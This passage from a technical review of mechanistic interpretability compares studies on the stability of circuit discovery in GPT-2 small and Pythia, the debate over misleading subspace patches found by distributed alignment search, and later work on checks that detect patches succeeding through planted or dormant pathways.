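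Standardising the metric reduced the flip rate to 59.4%, and standardising any other single choice reduced it less. Fixing the sample of prompts reduced it by only 0.1 percentage points. This small effect is compatible with the instability found in the 2025 study, because circuits with different connections can lie in the same layers and be about the same size.

In the median pair of circuits, 4% of the connections found in either circuit were in both. This figure is low in large part because the circuits differ in size, from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. Even if a circuit with 10,000 connections contains every connection in a circuit with 10, the two share only 0.1%. Based on the published counts, about 18% of all pairs combine these two sizes.

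### Why the random comparison reverses

Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random circuits of matching sizes. The discovered circuits looked less stable than the random ones when all sizes were pooled, but more stable when only circuits of the same size were compared.

| Connections | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
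| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |
| All sizes pooled | 7,561 | 73% | 68% |
| Same-size pairs only | 7,561 | 27% | 42% |

The reversal happens because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 of the model's heads and MLP layers. Every such circuit produces the same statement, so the statements match even though the circuits have nothing meaningful in common. These circuits make up almost half of the random sample, which lowers its pooled flip rate. Discovered circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections are more selective about which heads and layers they touch, and their statements can still differ.

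Comparing circuits of the same size is fairer, but the 27% disagreement rate mostly reflects very small circuits. Circuits with 10 connections make up just over half of the same-size pairs and, by calculation from the published table, nearly nine-tenths of the disagreements. Another 40% of the pairs involve circuits with at least 5,000 connections, which all yield the same statement and so lower the overall rate.

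The flip rate is 27.1% when the statement also omits size and mentions only layers. Mahale treats "early layers" and "late layers" as contradictory, but they may describe different stages of one mechanism, because the circuit that Wang and colleagues found detects the repeated name in earlier layers and copies the other name in later ones. The counts fit this reading, since the most common statement describes large circuits in early layers and the next most common describes small circuits in late layers.

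The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M, a model from a different family, but had not done so when the study was published.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed only the words in the prompts. The model's task was to copy from a repeated sequence, answering "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The words came from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed control. Three samples for each condition in each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

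The circuits looked specialised. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands (an average of 38.5% versus 36.6% in the largest model), and rare words produced larger circuits in the four larger models.

To test whether the differences mattered, the team started with the connections shared by all five conditions, added those found for only one band, and measured accuracy on every band. If these connections performed a special computation for rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, compared with 1 point for the same number of random connections. Across the five models, 81–97% of the benefit carried over to the other bands.

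To check that the method did not always find such transfer, the team also built a case with two mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six networks, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. Connections found for only one rule gave no benefit on the other, which makes the transfer between word bands much more convincing.

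The team repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement, where 94–99% of the benefit carried over between matched bands. Some of their other evidence is weaker:

- On the copying task, connections still helped their own band by 1.6–2.9 points more than the others. The team attributes this to resampling, because the advantage disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation left the larger models barely able to do the task, and under mean ablation the advantage in the three largest models was about 5–7 points, though not statistically significant.
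- The team swapped the residual stream between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time. They made these swaps at the layer where they worked best, which was often near the output. By then the stream may already contain the answer, so the swap says little about how the model found it.

They also found that a circuit's score can depend on how researchers keep it intact. Keeping every outgoing connection of the components in the shared core, instead of only the selected connections, raised the core's accuracy by 22–85 points. Miller and colleagues found the opposite for name completion, where testing individual connections gave the higher score, so the more detailed test isn't necessarily stricter.

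### Mahale's answer

If many circuits can carry out the same computation, Mahale's flip rate may only reflect which one each search happened to find. Mahale therefore checked whether the circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

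Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in their four larger models agreed on 78–93% of examples. But the circuits were right on about 88–96% of examples, so they would agree on roughly 79–92% even if their mistakes were unrelated. The agreement figure therefore adds little to the evidence from transfer.

Kappa doesn't establish whether successful circuits share a mechanism either. At the low end of Mahale's size range, average accuracy was only 51%, which is about chance if the choice is between two names. Circuits that barely do the task can't tell us about those that succeed. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 at sizes where accuracy reached 95%, which is harder to dismiss. But at that accuracy, kappa depends on whether the few mistakes coincide, and two versions of one mechanism could fail on different borderline prompts.

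The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they varied different things. One changed word frequency under a single method and mostly kept circuits that worked well, while the other changed the method and included circuits that worked badly. Mahale's practical conclusion would hold even if GPT-2 small had only one name-completion mechanism, because two analysts could still file different statements about it.

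### Evidence that would decide between them

Researchers could take circuits from Mahale's grid that are the same size and pass the same faithfulness test. They could then add the connections unique to one setting to a shared core and measure how much those connections help under the other settings, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did across word bands. Most of the benefit should carry over if there is one mechanism, but not if the settings pick out different ones.

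Comparing the circuits' logit differences on each prompt would be more informative than comparing right and wrong answers, because it would also show which prompts are difficult for each circuit. Running the search twice with the same settings but different prompts would give a baseline for how closely two circuits should match. If circuits from different settings share a mechanism, they should match about as closely as the two baseline circuits do.

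Prompts that repeat both names are a more specific test of whether a circuit relies on detecting repetition. A circuit that does should lose much of its preference for the right name, as the whole model does, while one that uses another cue should be less affected.

The planned replication on Pythia-160M will help because Bayat Makou and colleagues used the same model, but a similar flip rate there wouldn't show whether the circuits share a mechanism. Running the same grid on a known-answer circuit would be more informative. If the statements disagreed often in a network with only one mechanism, the flip rate would be measuring the method's instability. If they agreed there but not in GPT-2 small, the case for several mechanisms would be stronger.

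## A subspace patch that works through an unused pathway

The circuits in the last section consist of whole heads, layers and connections, but one component often carries several variables, so researchers also look for the part of an activation that carries a single variable. One variable they might look for is the position signal in the name-completion circuit, which encodes for later heads whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that seems to carry this signal when researchers patch it, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They called this an interpretability illusion, but the developers of the method they had used replied that it was not an illusion.

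### Patching along one direction

A direction v in an activation is a list of numbers of the same length, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. To find how far an activation lies along v, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. This number is the projection p. Subspace patching along v, from a source run A into a base run B, gives

patched activation = activation_B + (p_A − p_B) × v.

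After the patch, the projection onto v comes from A, and everything orthogonal to v still comes from B. To patch a larger subspace, researchers do the same for several mutually orthogonal directions.

Researchers still have to find the right direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose. DAS swaps rotated coordinates between two runs.

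They use a tiny network that computes AND, with 1 for true and 0 for false, to show why a rotation is needed. Its two hidden neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20°, and it outputs "true" if their sum is above 1.8. On the input (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94, so the output is "false". If the first neuron stored the first input, replacing its value with the 0.60 it holds on (1, 1) should change the output to "true". But 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, so the output stays "false". Rotating the neurons' values back by 20° recovers the two inputs. Replacing the first of these with its value from the run on (1, 1) gives (1, 1), and the network outputs "true".

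In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it by gradient descent. The training objective depends only on the network's output, so any direction that changes the output correctly satisfies it, regardless of the mechanism.

### A toy network with an idle unit

Makelov and colleagues illustrated what can go wrong using a network that copies its input x to its output. Its input weights are (1, 0, 1), so the three hidden units hold (x, 0, x). Its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first also holds x but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant because it is zero on every real input, although it would affect the output if it were not zero.

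Now we patch from a run on 5 into a run on 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source activation is (5, 0, 5), which has a projection of 5/√2, and the base activation is (1, 0, 1), which has a projection of 1/√2. The difference is 4/√2. Multiplying it by the direction gives (2, 2, 0), and adding this to the base activation gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the input with 5.

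| Patched from 5 into 1 | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units, each swapped | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The patch works because the direction combines two units, neither of which would change the output if patched alone. The first unit differs between the runs, so their projections onto the direction differ. The formula adds that difference along the whole direction, which also changes the second unit, and the second unit can change the output. The third unit still holds 1, so the patch does not act through the route that the network uses.

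The strongest such direction mixes a disconnected direction and a dormant one equally. If v is cos α times the disconnected direction plus sin α times the dormant one, patching along v causes a change along the dormant direction proportional to cos α × sin α, which is largest at 45°. DAS will therefore tend to find such a mix if no better direction is available.

### The direction in GPT-2 small

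The layer 8 MLP in GPT-2 small is a likely place for the same thing to happen. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position signal to the residual stream, and name movers in later layers read it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the MLP in between.

Makelov and colleagues patched between pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". If a direction carries the position signal, patching it should make the name movers attend to the wrong name and the model answer "John". They used DAS to find a direction with this effect, then tested it with names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in the training data.

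They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, which averaged about 3.3 before patching. A reduction of 100% makes the two logits equal, and a larger one makes the wrong name's logit higher. A negative reduction means the patch increased the difference in favor of the right name.

| Patched at the last position | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
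|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, part unread by name movers removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, while copying just one direction of it removed nearly half the logit difference. A researcher who saw only the second result might add this layer to the circuit.

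### Splitting a direction into two parts

The decomposition check tests whether a direction works in the same way as the one in the toy network. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a weight matrix W turns their values into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions must therefore be disconnected, because changes along them add nothing to the stream. Any direction v splits into a part n that lies in those dimensions and a remainder r at right angles to them. If Δ is the difference between the source and base activations, patching along v changes the layer's output by

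(Δ · n + Δ · r) × Wr.

The disconnected part, n, doesn't affect the direction of what the patch adds to the layer's output, which is Wr, but it can affect the size through Δ · n. The check removes n and patches along r alone. If Δ · n produced most of the original effect, the effect should largely disappear.

In the MLP layer, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix expected of the strongest misleading direction. The disconnected part separated the two name orders much more clearly than the remainder did. The layer's output barely depended on name order in normal runs, but depended on it strongly after the patch.

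The layer might still carry the position signal in two forms that normally cancel. In that case, patching one form alone would change the output even though patching the whole layer would change little. Makelov and colleagues' best evidence against this comes from an MLP layer with random weights, which had learned nothing. They trained a direction in this layer with DAS and added the change caused by the patch to the real layer's output. This direction reduced the logit difference even more than the original one.

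DAS would therefore probably find such a direction in layer 8 whether or not training had put a position signal there, so finding one is little evidence for the signal. DAS can find one because of where the layer sits. The layer receives information about name order from the stream, and W can write to any direction in the stream, including the one the name movers read. Makelov and colleagues expect DAS to find such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. They also think it unlikely that so many layers contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

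Using more directions didn't solve the problem. Patching a learned 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP layer reduced the logit difference by 62%, but the reduction fell to 17% when the team patched the disconnected and remaining parts as separate directions.

### A direction that survived

The learned direction in the residual stream lost much less of its effect, which fell from 140.7% to 127.5%. The comparison is not exact, because no part of the stream after layer 8 is disconnected from everything later, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the queries of three name-mover heads can't read. Those queries read only 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions, but those dimensions contained 91% of the learned direction's length, compared with about half for a random direction.

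Two other results support the learned direction. The team calculated which direction in the stream most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity to the learned direction was 0.78, where identical directions score 1 and random ones score around 0.03. The heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as writing the position signal were the only ones whose output along the learned direction depended on the name order.

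The location also helps, because everything that earlier layers have computed at the last position passes through the residual stream at this point, so no signal there can bypass the patch. A patch in the MLP layer, by contrast, creates a second signal while the real one bypasses it in the stream.

Oddly, the learned direction has a larger effect than the whole stream that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, this can happen when the rest of the activation pushes the output in the opposite direction.

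### Why editing a fact doesn't locate it

Makelov and colleagues found a starker example in factual recall. They took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL, a larger model, recalls correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching it would replace the first answer with the second. In many layers, this usually worked. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole layer had almost no effect.

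This bears on ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. Edits also work in layers that don't seem to store the fact, although researchers had hoped that a successful edit would show where the model stores it. ROME replaces a weight matrix W in the layer with W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an activation x, this adds (b · x) × a to the layer's output. Patching along v from x′ into x adds (v · x′ − v · x) × Wv. In both cases, the change to the output is a fixed vector scaled by one number that depends on the activation.

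Makelov and colleagues proved that for every patch along one direction, some edit of this kind has the same effect on the layer's output at the patched token. Conversely, they could closely approximate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 by intervening on a single direction. After they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

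An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This doesn't make the edit faulty, since its purpose is to change the model, but its success is not evidence of where the fact was stored.

### Whether the check rejects a genuine direction

Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to both the evidence and the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. (This is a different Wu from the one cited for the permutation networks.) They first applied the decomposition check to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees is genuine.

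The direction is (0, 0, 1). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and only the part of the direction parallel to them can affect the output. The direction therefore splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the whole direction gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues calculated that patching along the remainder gives an output of 1.8. The output changes by 0.8 instead of 4, so the genuine direction keeps only 20% of its effect and the check would reject it.

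That figure depends on the length of the remainder, which is about 0.45. The patching formula uses the direction twice, once to measure the difference and once to add it back. This multiplies the effect by the length squared, or 0.2, which accounts for the entire loss. Makelov and colleagues defined the check as patching along the line that the remainder spans, which means scaling the remainder to length 1. The rescaled direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5, gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so nothing is lost, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger.

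But the misleading direction also passes. Because this network has a single output, only one line through its hidden space can affect that output, and removing the disconnected part of almost any direction leaves that line. After rescaling, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5.

| Direction in the toy network | Whole direction | Remainder, not rescaled | Remainder, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
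| Third unit (genuine) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 (misleading) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the misleading direction even does better on the check than the genuine one. So Wu and colleagues were wrong about how the genuine direction does on the check as defined, but right that the check can't identify genuine directions in this network.

The objection is weaker for GPT-2 small, where the layer has 768 outputs, so different directions can leave different remainders. The MLP direction kept 29% of its effect and the residual-stream direction kept 91%, although the team removed the disconnected part differently in each case. The check distinguished the two directions, as it needed to, but two cases don't establish how much loss should count as a failure.

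### Whether a 4.2% flip rate is a finding

Wu and colleagues' second objection was that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers. GPT-2 small gets about 92% of these prompts right, and their earlier work on a larger model had reached flip rates of around 85%. By their standard, a 4.2% flip rate means that DAS found no relevant structure, so there was no finding that could mislead anyone.

They also distrusted the logit difference because it can change a lot while the model's behaviour barely changes. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. This applies when the two names start out almost equally likely, but GPT-2 small starts with odds of about 27 to 1 in favour of the right name. A 46.7% reduction in the logit difference takes an average prompt to about 6 to 1, which is a real loss of confidence, even though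 the answer usually stays the same.

Makelov and colleagues expected the low flip rate. Four heads write the position signal and three others do most of the reading, so a single component may contribute a lot without changing the answer on its own. If their effects added together, three components like this one would be enough to flip the answer.

Wu and colleagues' own experiments support this reply. They trained DAS on individual heads in layer 8, including two that Wang and colleagues had identified as sources of the position signal. Every head had a flip rate of 0%, and the two together stayed below 20%. If a flip rate of 4.2% showed that a component carries no relevant structure, these results would imply the same about the two heads, contradicting Wang and colleagues' finding.

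The objection still matters in practice. A researcher who relied on flip rates would never have added the MLP layer to the circuit, so this direction would have misled only those who counted partial effects. But circuit researchers often have to count them, because a single component rarely determines the answer.

### Facts learned one pair at a time

The factual-recall patches did flip answers, so Wu and colleagues criticised how the directions were trained. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction supports only the algorithm "return the other prompt's answer", which fits any model that answers both prompts, and the direction may not work on other pairs.

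This objection shows that the experiment isn't a fair test of DAS. A researcher looking for where a model stores cities would train on many facts and test on new ones, and many of these directions would probably fail that test. The objection doesn't affect the algebra that connects patches to edits. ROME also changes one fact at a time, so a successful edit in a layer is still weak evidence that the layer stores the fact.

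Overfitting doesn't explain the name-completion result either, because that direction worked on names and a template that weren't in the DAS training data. Testing on held-out data can't reveal a dormant pathway if the pathway works equally well on new prompts.

Wu and colleagues also pointed out that plots of how strongly each part of the direction separates the two name orders show only correlation. Neurons that correlate strongly with a concept may have little causal effect on behaviour. However, Makelov and colleagues also patched each part and measured the result.

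### A fact of geometry

The last and most fundamental objection is that even a faithful direction may contain a disconnected part. On real inputs, a network's activations vary only within a limited region, which in the toy network is the line through (1, 0, 1). Training doesn't force this region to be at right angles to the disconnected dimensions, and in general it won't be. Wu and colleagues concluded that the phenomenon is a fact about the geometry of representations, and that a well-supported example would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

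They supported this with another description of the toy network. In coordinates that include the misleading direction, the output is x − x + x, where the misleading direction supplies the first x, a second direction cancels it, and the third unit supplies the last one. When the input is 1, patching 5 into the first term gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Seen this way, the patch replaces a real copy of the input, and both descriptions of the network are equally correct.

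Makelov and colleagues had already conceded something similar in an appendix. They found a rotation in which the misleading direction by itself carries the input to the output, while the third unit becomes a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. The numbers therefore aren't enough to determine which direction is genuine in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues argue that a real transformer is different because its heads and MLP layers are separate parts that tend to do different jobs. Making the MLP direction look genuine would require coordinates that mix the MLP layer with the residual stream.

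That is a reasonable basis for preferring one account, but it depends on an assumption about which units an explanation should use. Makelov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general definition of a true mechanistic explanation to use as a standard for calling another one illusory.

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers are asking different questions. If they want to know what an intervention can make the network do, the dormant pathway is a real finding. But a circuit explanation usually describes what the network does on ordinary inputs, and a pathway that carries almost nothing until someone patches it is not part of that. On this second question, Makelov and colleagues have the stronger argument, mainly because of the whole-layer patch and the random weights. The decomposition check adds less support than they suggest.

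### What both sides accept

Wu and colleagues repeated the name-completion experiment and got almost the same results, with flip rates of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP layer's hidden activations. Like Makelov and colleagues, they concluded that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about name position. They also traced where the signal appears, and found flip rates of 11% in the stream entering layer 8, 48% in the attention output, 0% in the MLP layer's output and 69% in the stream leaving the layer. We would expect 0% in the MLP layer's output if the pathway were dormant, because W has already discarded the disconnected part by then, but the difference between 0% and 4% is too small to be strong evidence.

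Both teams expect to find directions like this in many MLP layers. Both also accept that DAS can find faithful directions, and that several accounts of a network can fit the same interventions. Atticus Geiger, lead author of the original DAS paper, signed the reply and later co-authored the conference version of the work, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). This version kept the word "illusion" and the same GPT-2 results, but noted that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

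The practical advice in both versions is to run DAS where all the information has to pass, especially in the residual stream, and to back up the effect on the output with other evidence. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines the wider problem of interventions that push activations outside their natural range. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the advice about location but chooses subspaces differently. It trains them to depend on each other as little as possible, rather than to produce a large patching effect, so the training does not particularly favor pairing a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

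## How well the checks for misleading patches work

The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small worked through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant, Han and colleagues studied the wider problem of interventions that create activations unlike any the network produces by itself. They showed that such interventions are common and can mislead researchers, but they had no reliable way to tell the harmful cases from the harmless ones. Later studies have measured how well the available checks work.

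### Activations outside the natural range

Patching combines parts of two activations, and the network may never produce that combination naturally. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues proved that the only convex shape that avoids this for every pair of points is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three common methods, including DAS, on language models, and all three moved activations away from the natural ones.

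*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studies steering, which adds a fixed vector to an activation to change the model's behaviour. In its two test cases, the vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change, and vectors of natural length had little effect.

A shift is harmless if later layers ignore the direction in which it moves the activation. It is a problem for a circuit claim if it switches on a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues show this with three hidden units that read four numbers, h₁ to h₄. Each unit outputs zero if its sum is negative, and the network answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise:

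- Unit 1 computes 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5.
- Unit 2 computes h₂ − 0.5.
- Unit 3 computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄.

To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average A activation minus the average B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A input (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
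| First B input (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B input (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input, patched (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input, patched (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches succeed, but the first does so through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Grant and colleagues point out that moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations removes this false success. But it also removes the second success, which came through a unit that A inputs activate. Both patched activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are inactive and the answer is B.

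A patch can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In an extended version of the example, the first patch gives A in some contexts, but in others it gives a third answer, C, which no natural input would give in those contexts. Researchers can't test every context, so they can't fully rule out this problem.

To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS training that pulls patched activations towards natural ones. A small penalty brought the activations closer without lowering accuracy, but they caution that this doesn't guarantee that every hidden pathway is inactive.

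*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score a chatbot's answers during training, flags a patch when the patched activation is more than 2 units from the average, measured relative to how much natural activations vary in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). It calls a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. If the library applies its published formula to all 768 numbers of a GPT-2-sized activation, a typical natural activation would be at a distance of about √768, or 28. The threshold would then flag nearly every patch, and the pernicious label would depend almost entirely on the size of the effect.

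### Planting pathways in real models

Researchers need cases in which they know why a patch succeeded to test whether a check works. Liu and Chen created such cases in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after ones such as "The king from Paris said that".

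Each planted unit turns on when the input to a later MLP layer exceeds a threshold along one direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt reaches. If that value is 5, for example, the threshold might be 5.4. The unit then stays off on every test prompt, but if a patch raises the value to 6, it turns on and pushes the model towards an answer.

Some pathways are new units, some drive one existing neuron, and some spread their effect over 64 neurons. These are visible pathways, because individual neurons leave their natural range. An in-range pathway spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

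Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream about 1.4 million times, using methods including whole-state patches, mean-difference patches and DAS. They scaled many of these interventions well beyond their usual size. They then turned off the planted pathways to find out why each successful patch had worked. If the answer changed back, the patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

### Distance from natural activations

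Each check's score is the probability that it rates a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one. A perfect check scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the range of average scores across the four models and two tasks.

| Check | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
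| Grant and colleagues' algorithm | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping each later neuron | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activity towards natural activity, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than guessing on the gender task in every model, because the misleading successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger change.

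Distance is little help in judging successful patches, which are the ones researchers base circuit claims on. It does better when failed interventions are included, scoring about 0.65–0.84 at picking out interventions that depend mostly on visible pathways.

Grant and colleagues' algorithm takes the part of the patched activation that differs from nearby natural activations, adds it to other natural activations and measures how much the output changes. It did better than the distance check on visible pathways, but worse than guessing on most in-range pathways.

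### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's own check looks at what happens after the patch. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range that contains 99.8% of its values on natural prompts with the same answer. They rerun the patched model with every such neuron held within its range, and calculate

hidden-pathway contribution = margin lost / typical natural margin,

where the margin is the logit difference in favour of the patched model's answer. Suppose a patch produces a margin of 3, clamping turns it into −1, and the typical natural margin is 4. The contribution is 4/4 = 1, so the patch depended heavily on unusual activity. If clamping reduces the margin only from 3 to 2.8, the contribution is 0.05.

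The high scores on visible pathways come partly from the design of the test. Clamping a new unit to its natural range, which is zero, switches it off, and Liu and Chen determined the right answer in nearly the same way. The in-range pathways are a fairer test, and the check is unreliable on them because no neuron needs clamping.

A variant first moves each later layer's activity towards the 30 most similar natural examples, which can reveal unusual combinations. It scored 0.73–0.85 on in-range pathways in the Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B, but on the gender task it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B. In-range pathways therefore remain an unsolved problem.

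Results also vary between runs. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

### DAS finds the planted pathways

Makelov and colleagues had argued that DAS would find a dormant pathway if no better direction was available. In tests with planted pathways, DAS often found one even when the model had a mechanism of its own. When DAS was trained with visible pathways present, 81–100% of its successes on the gender task got more than half of their margin from those pathways. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share of such successes was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

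Liu and Chen also prevented DAS from using the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most or the direction it had learned in the unmodified model, which should have removed most of the genuine signal. When visible pathways were present, DAS still succeeded on 8–26% of gender prompts, and 76–100% of those successes depended mostly on the pathways.

In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers helped ordinary DAS on the gender task. The penalty cut the share of successes that depended on visible pathways from nearly all to under 5%, though the success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. It did not help the restricted version, whose remaining successes still depended almost entirely on those pathways.

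### What the check finds in unmodified models

Planted pathways can't show how common natural ones are, so Liu and Chen also applied the clamping check to unmodified models. For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task had a contribution above 1. Even when DAS was barred from just one main direction and the direction it had learned before, none of its 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B had a contribution above 1.

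Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. About 30% of restricted DAS's successes on agreement and 12–14% on gender had a contribution above 1. All of these successes were at the last position of the prompt and involved ordinary neurons pushed outside their range, not dormant ones. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows which mechanism produced the answers.

The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring only about visible pathways. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. Clamping also covered only MLP neurons at the last position. The results don't contradict the example from Makelov and colleagues, because the patches were in the residual stream, where they had expected fewer misleading directions than in an MLP layer's hidden activations.

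### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz compare patching along a learned direction with patching the whole state at the same site. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on from that site. They prove that if researchers split an activation into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole. This approximation treats the output as a linear function of the activation, which is accurate for small changes.

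Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and changing the prompt adds 1 to the first and leaves the second unchanged. The output is the sum of the coordinates, so copying the whole activation changes the output by 1. Suppose we instead patch only along the direction (0.924, 0.383), which lies halfway between the change in the activation, (1, 0), and the direction that determines the output, (1, 1).

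| What is copied | Change in activation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along the learned direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The rest | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The part has a larger effect because it changes the second coordinate, which the prompt doesn't change. The rest cancels that change. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest counteracts some of the part's effect, so a larger effect doesn't mean that a direction isolates the variable better.

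If the output depends only on the second coordinate, copying the whole activation has no effect, but copying along (0.707, 0.707) changes the output by 0.5. The same pattern appears in Makelov and colleagues' example, where a disconnected direction and a dormant one had an effect only when combined.

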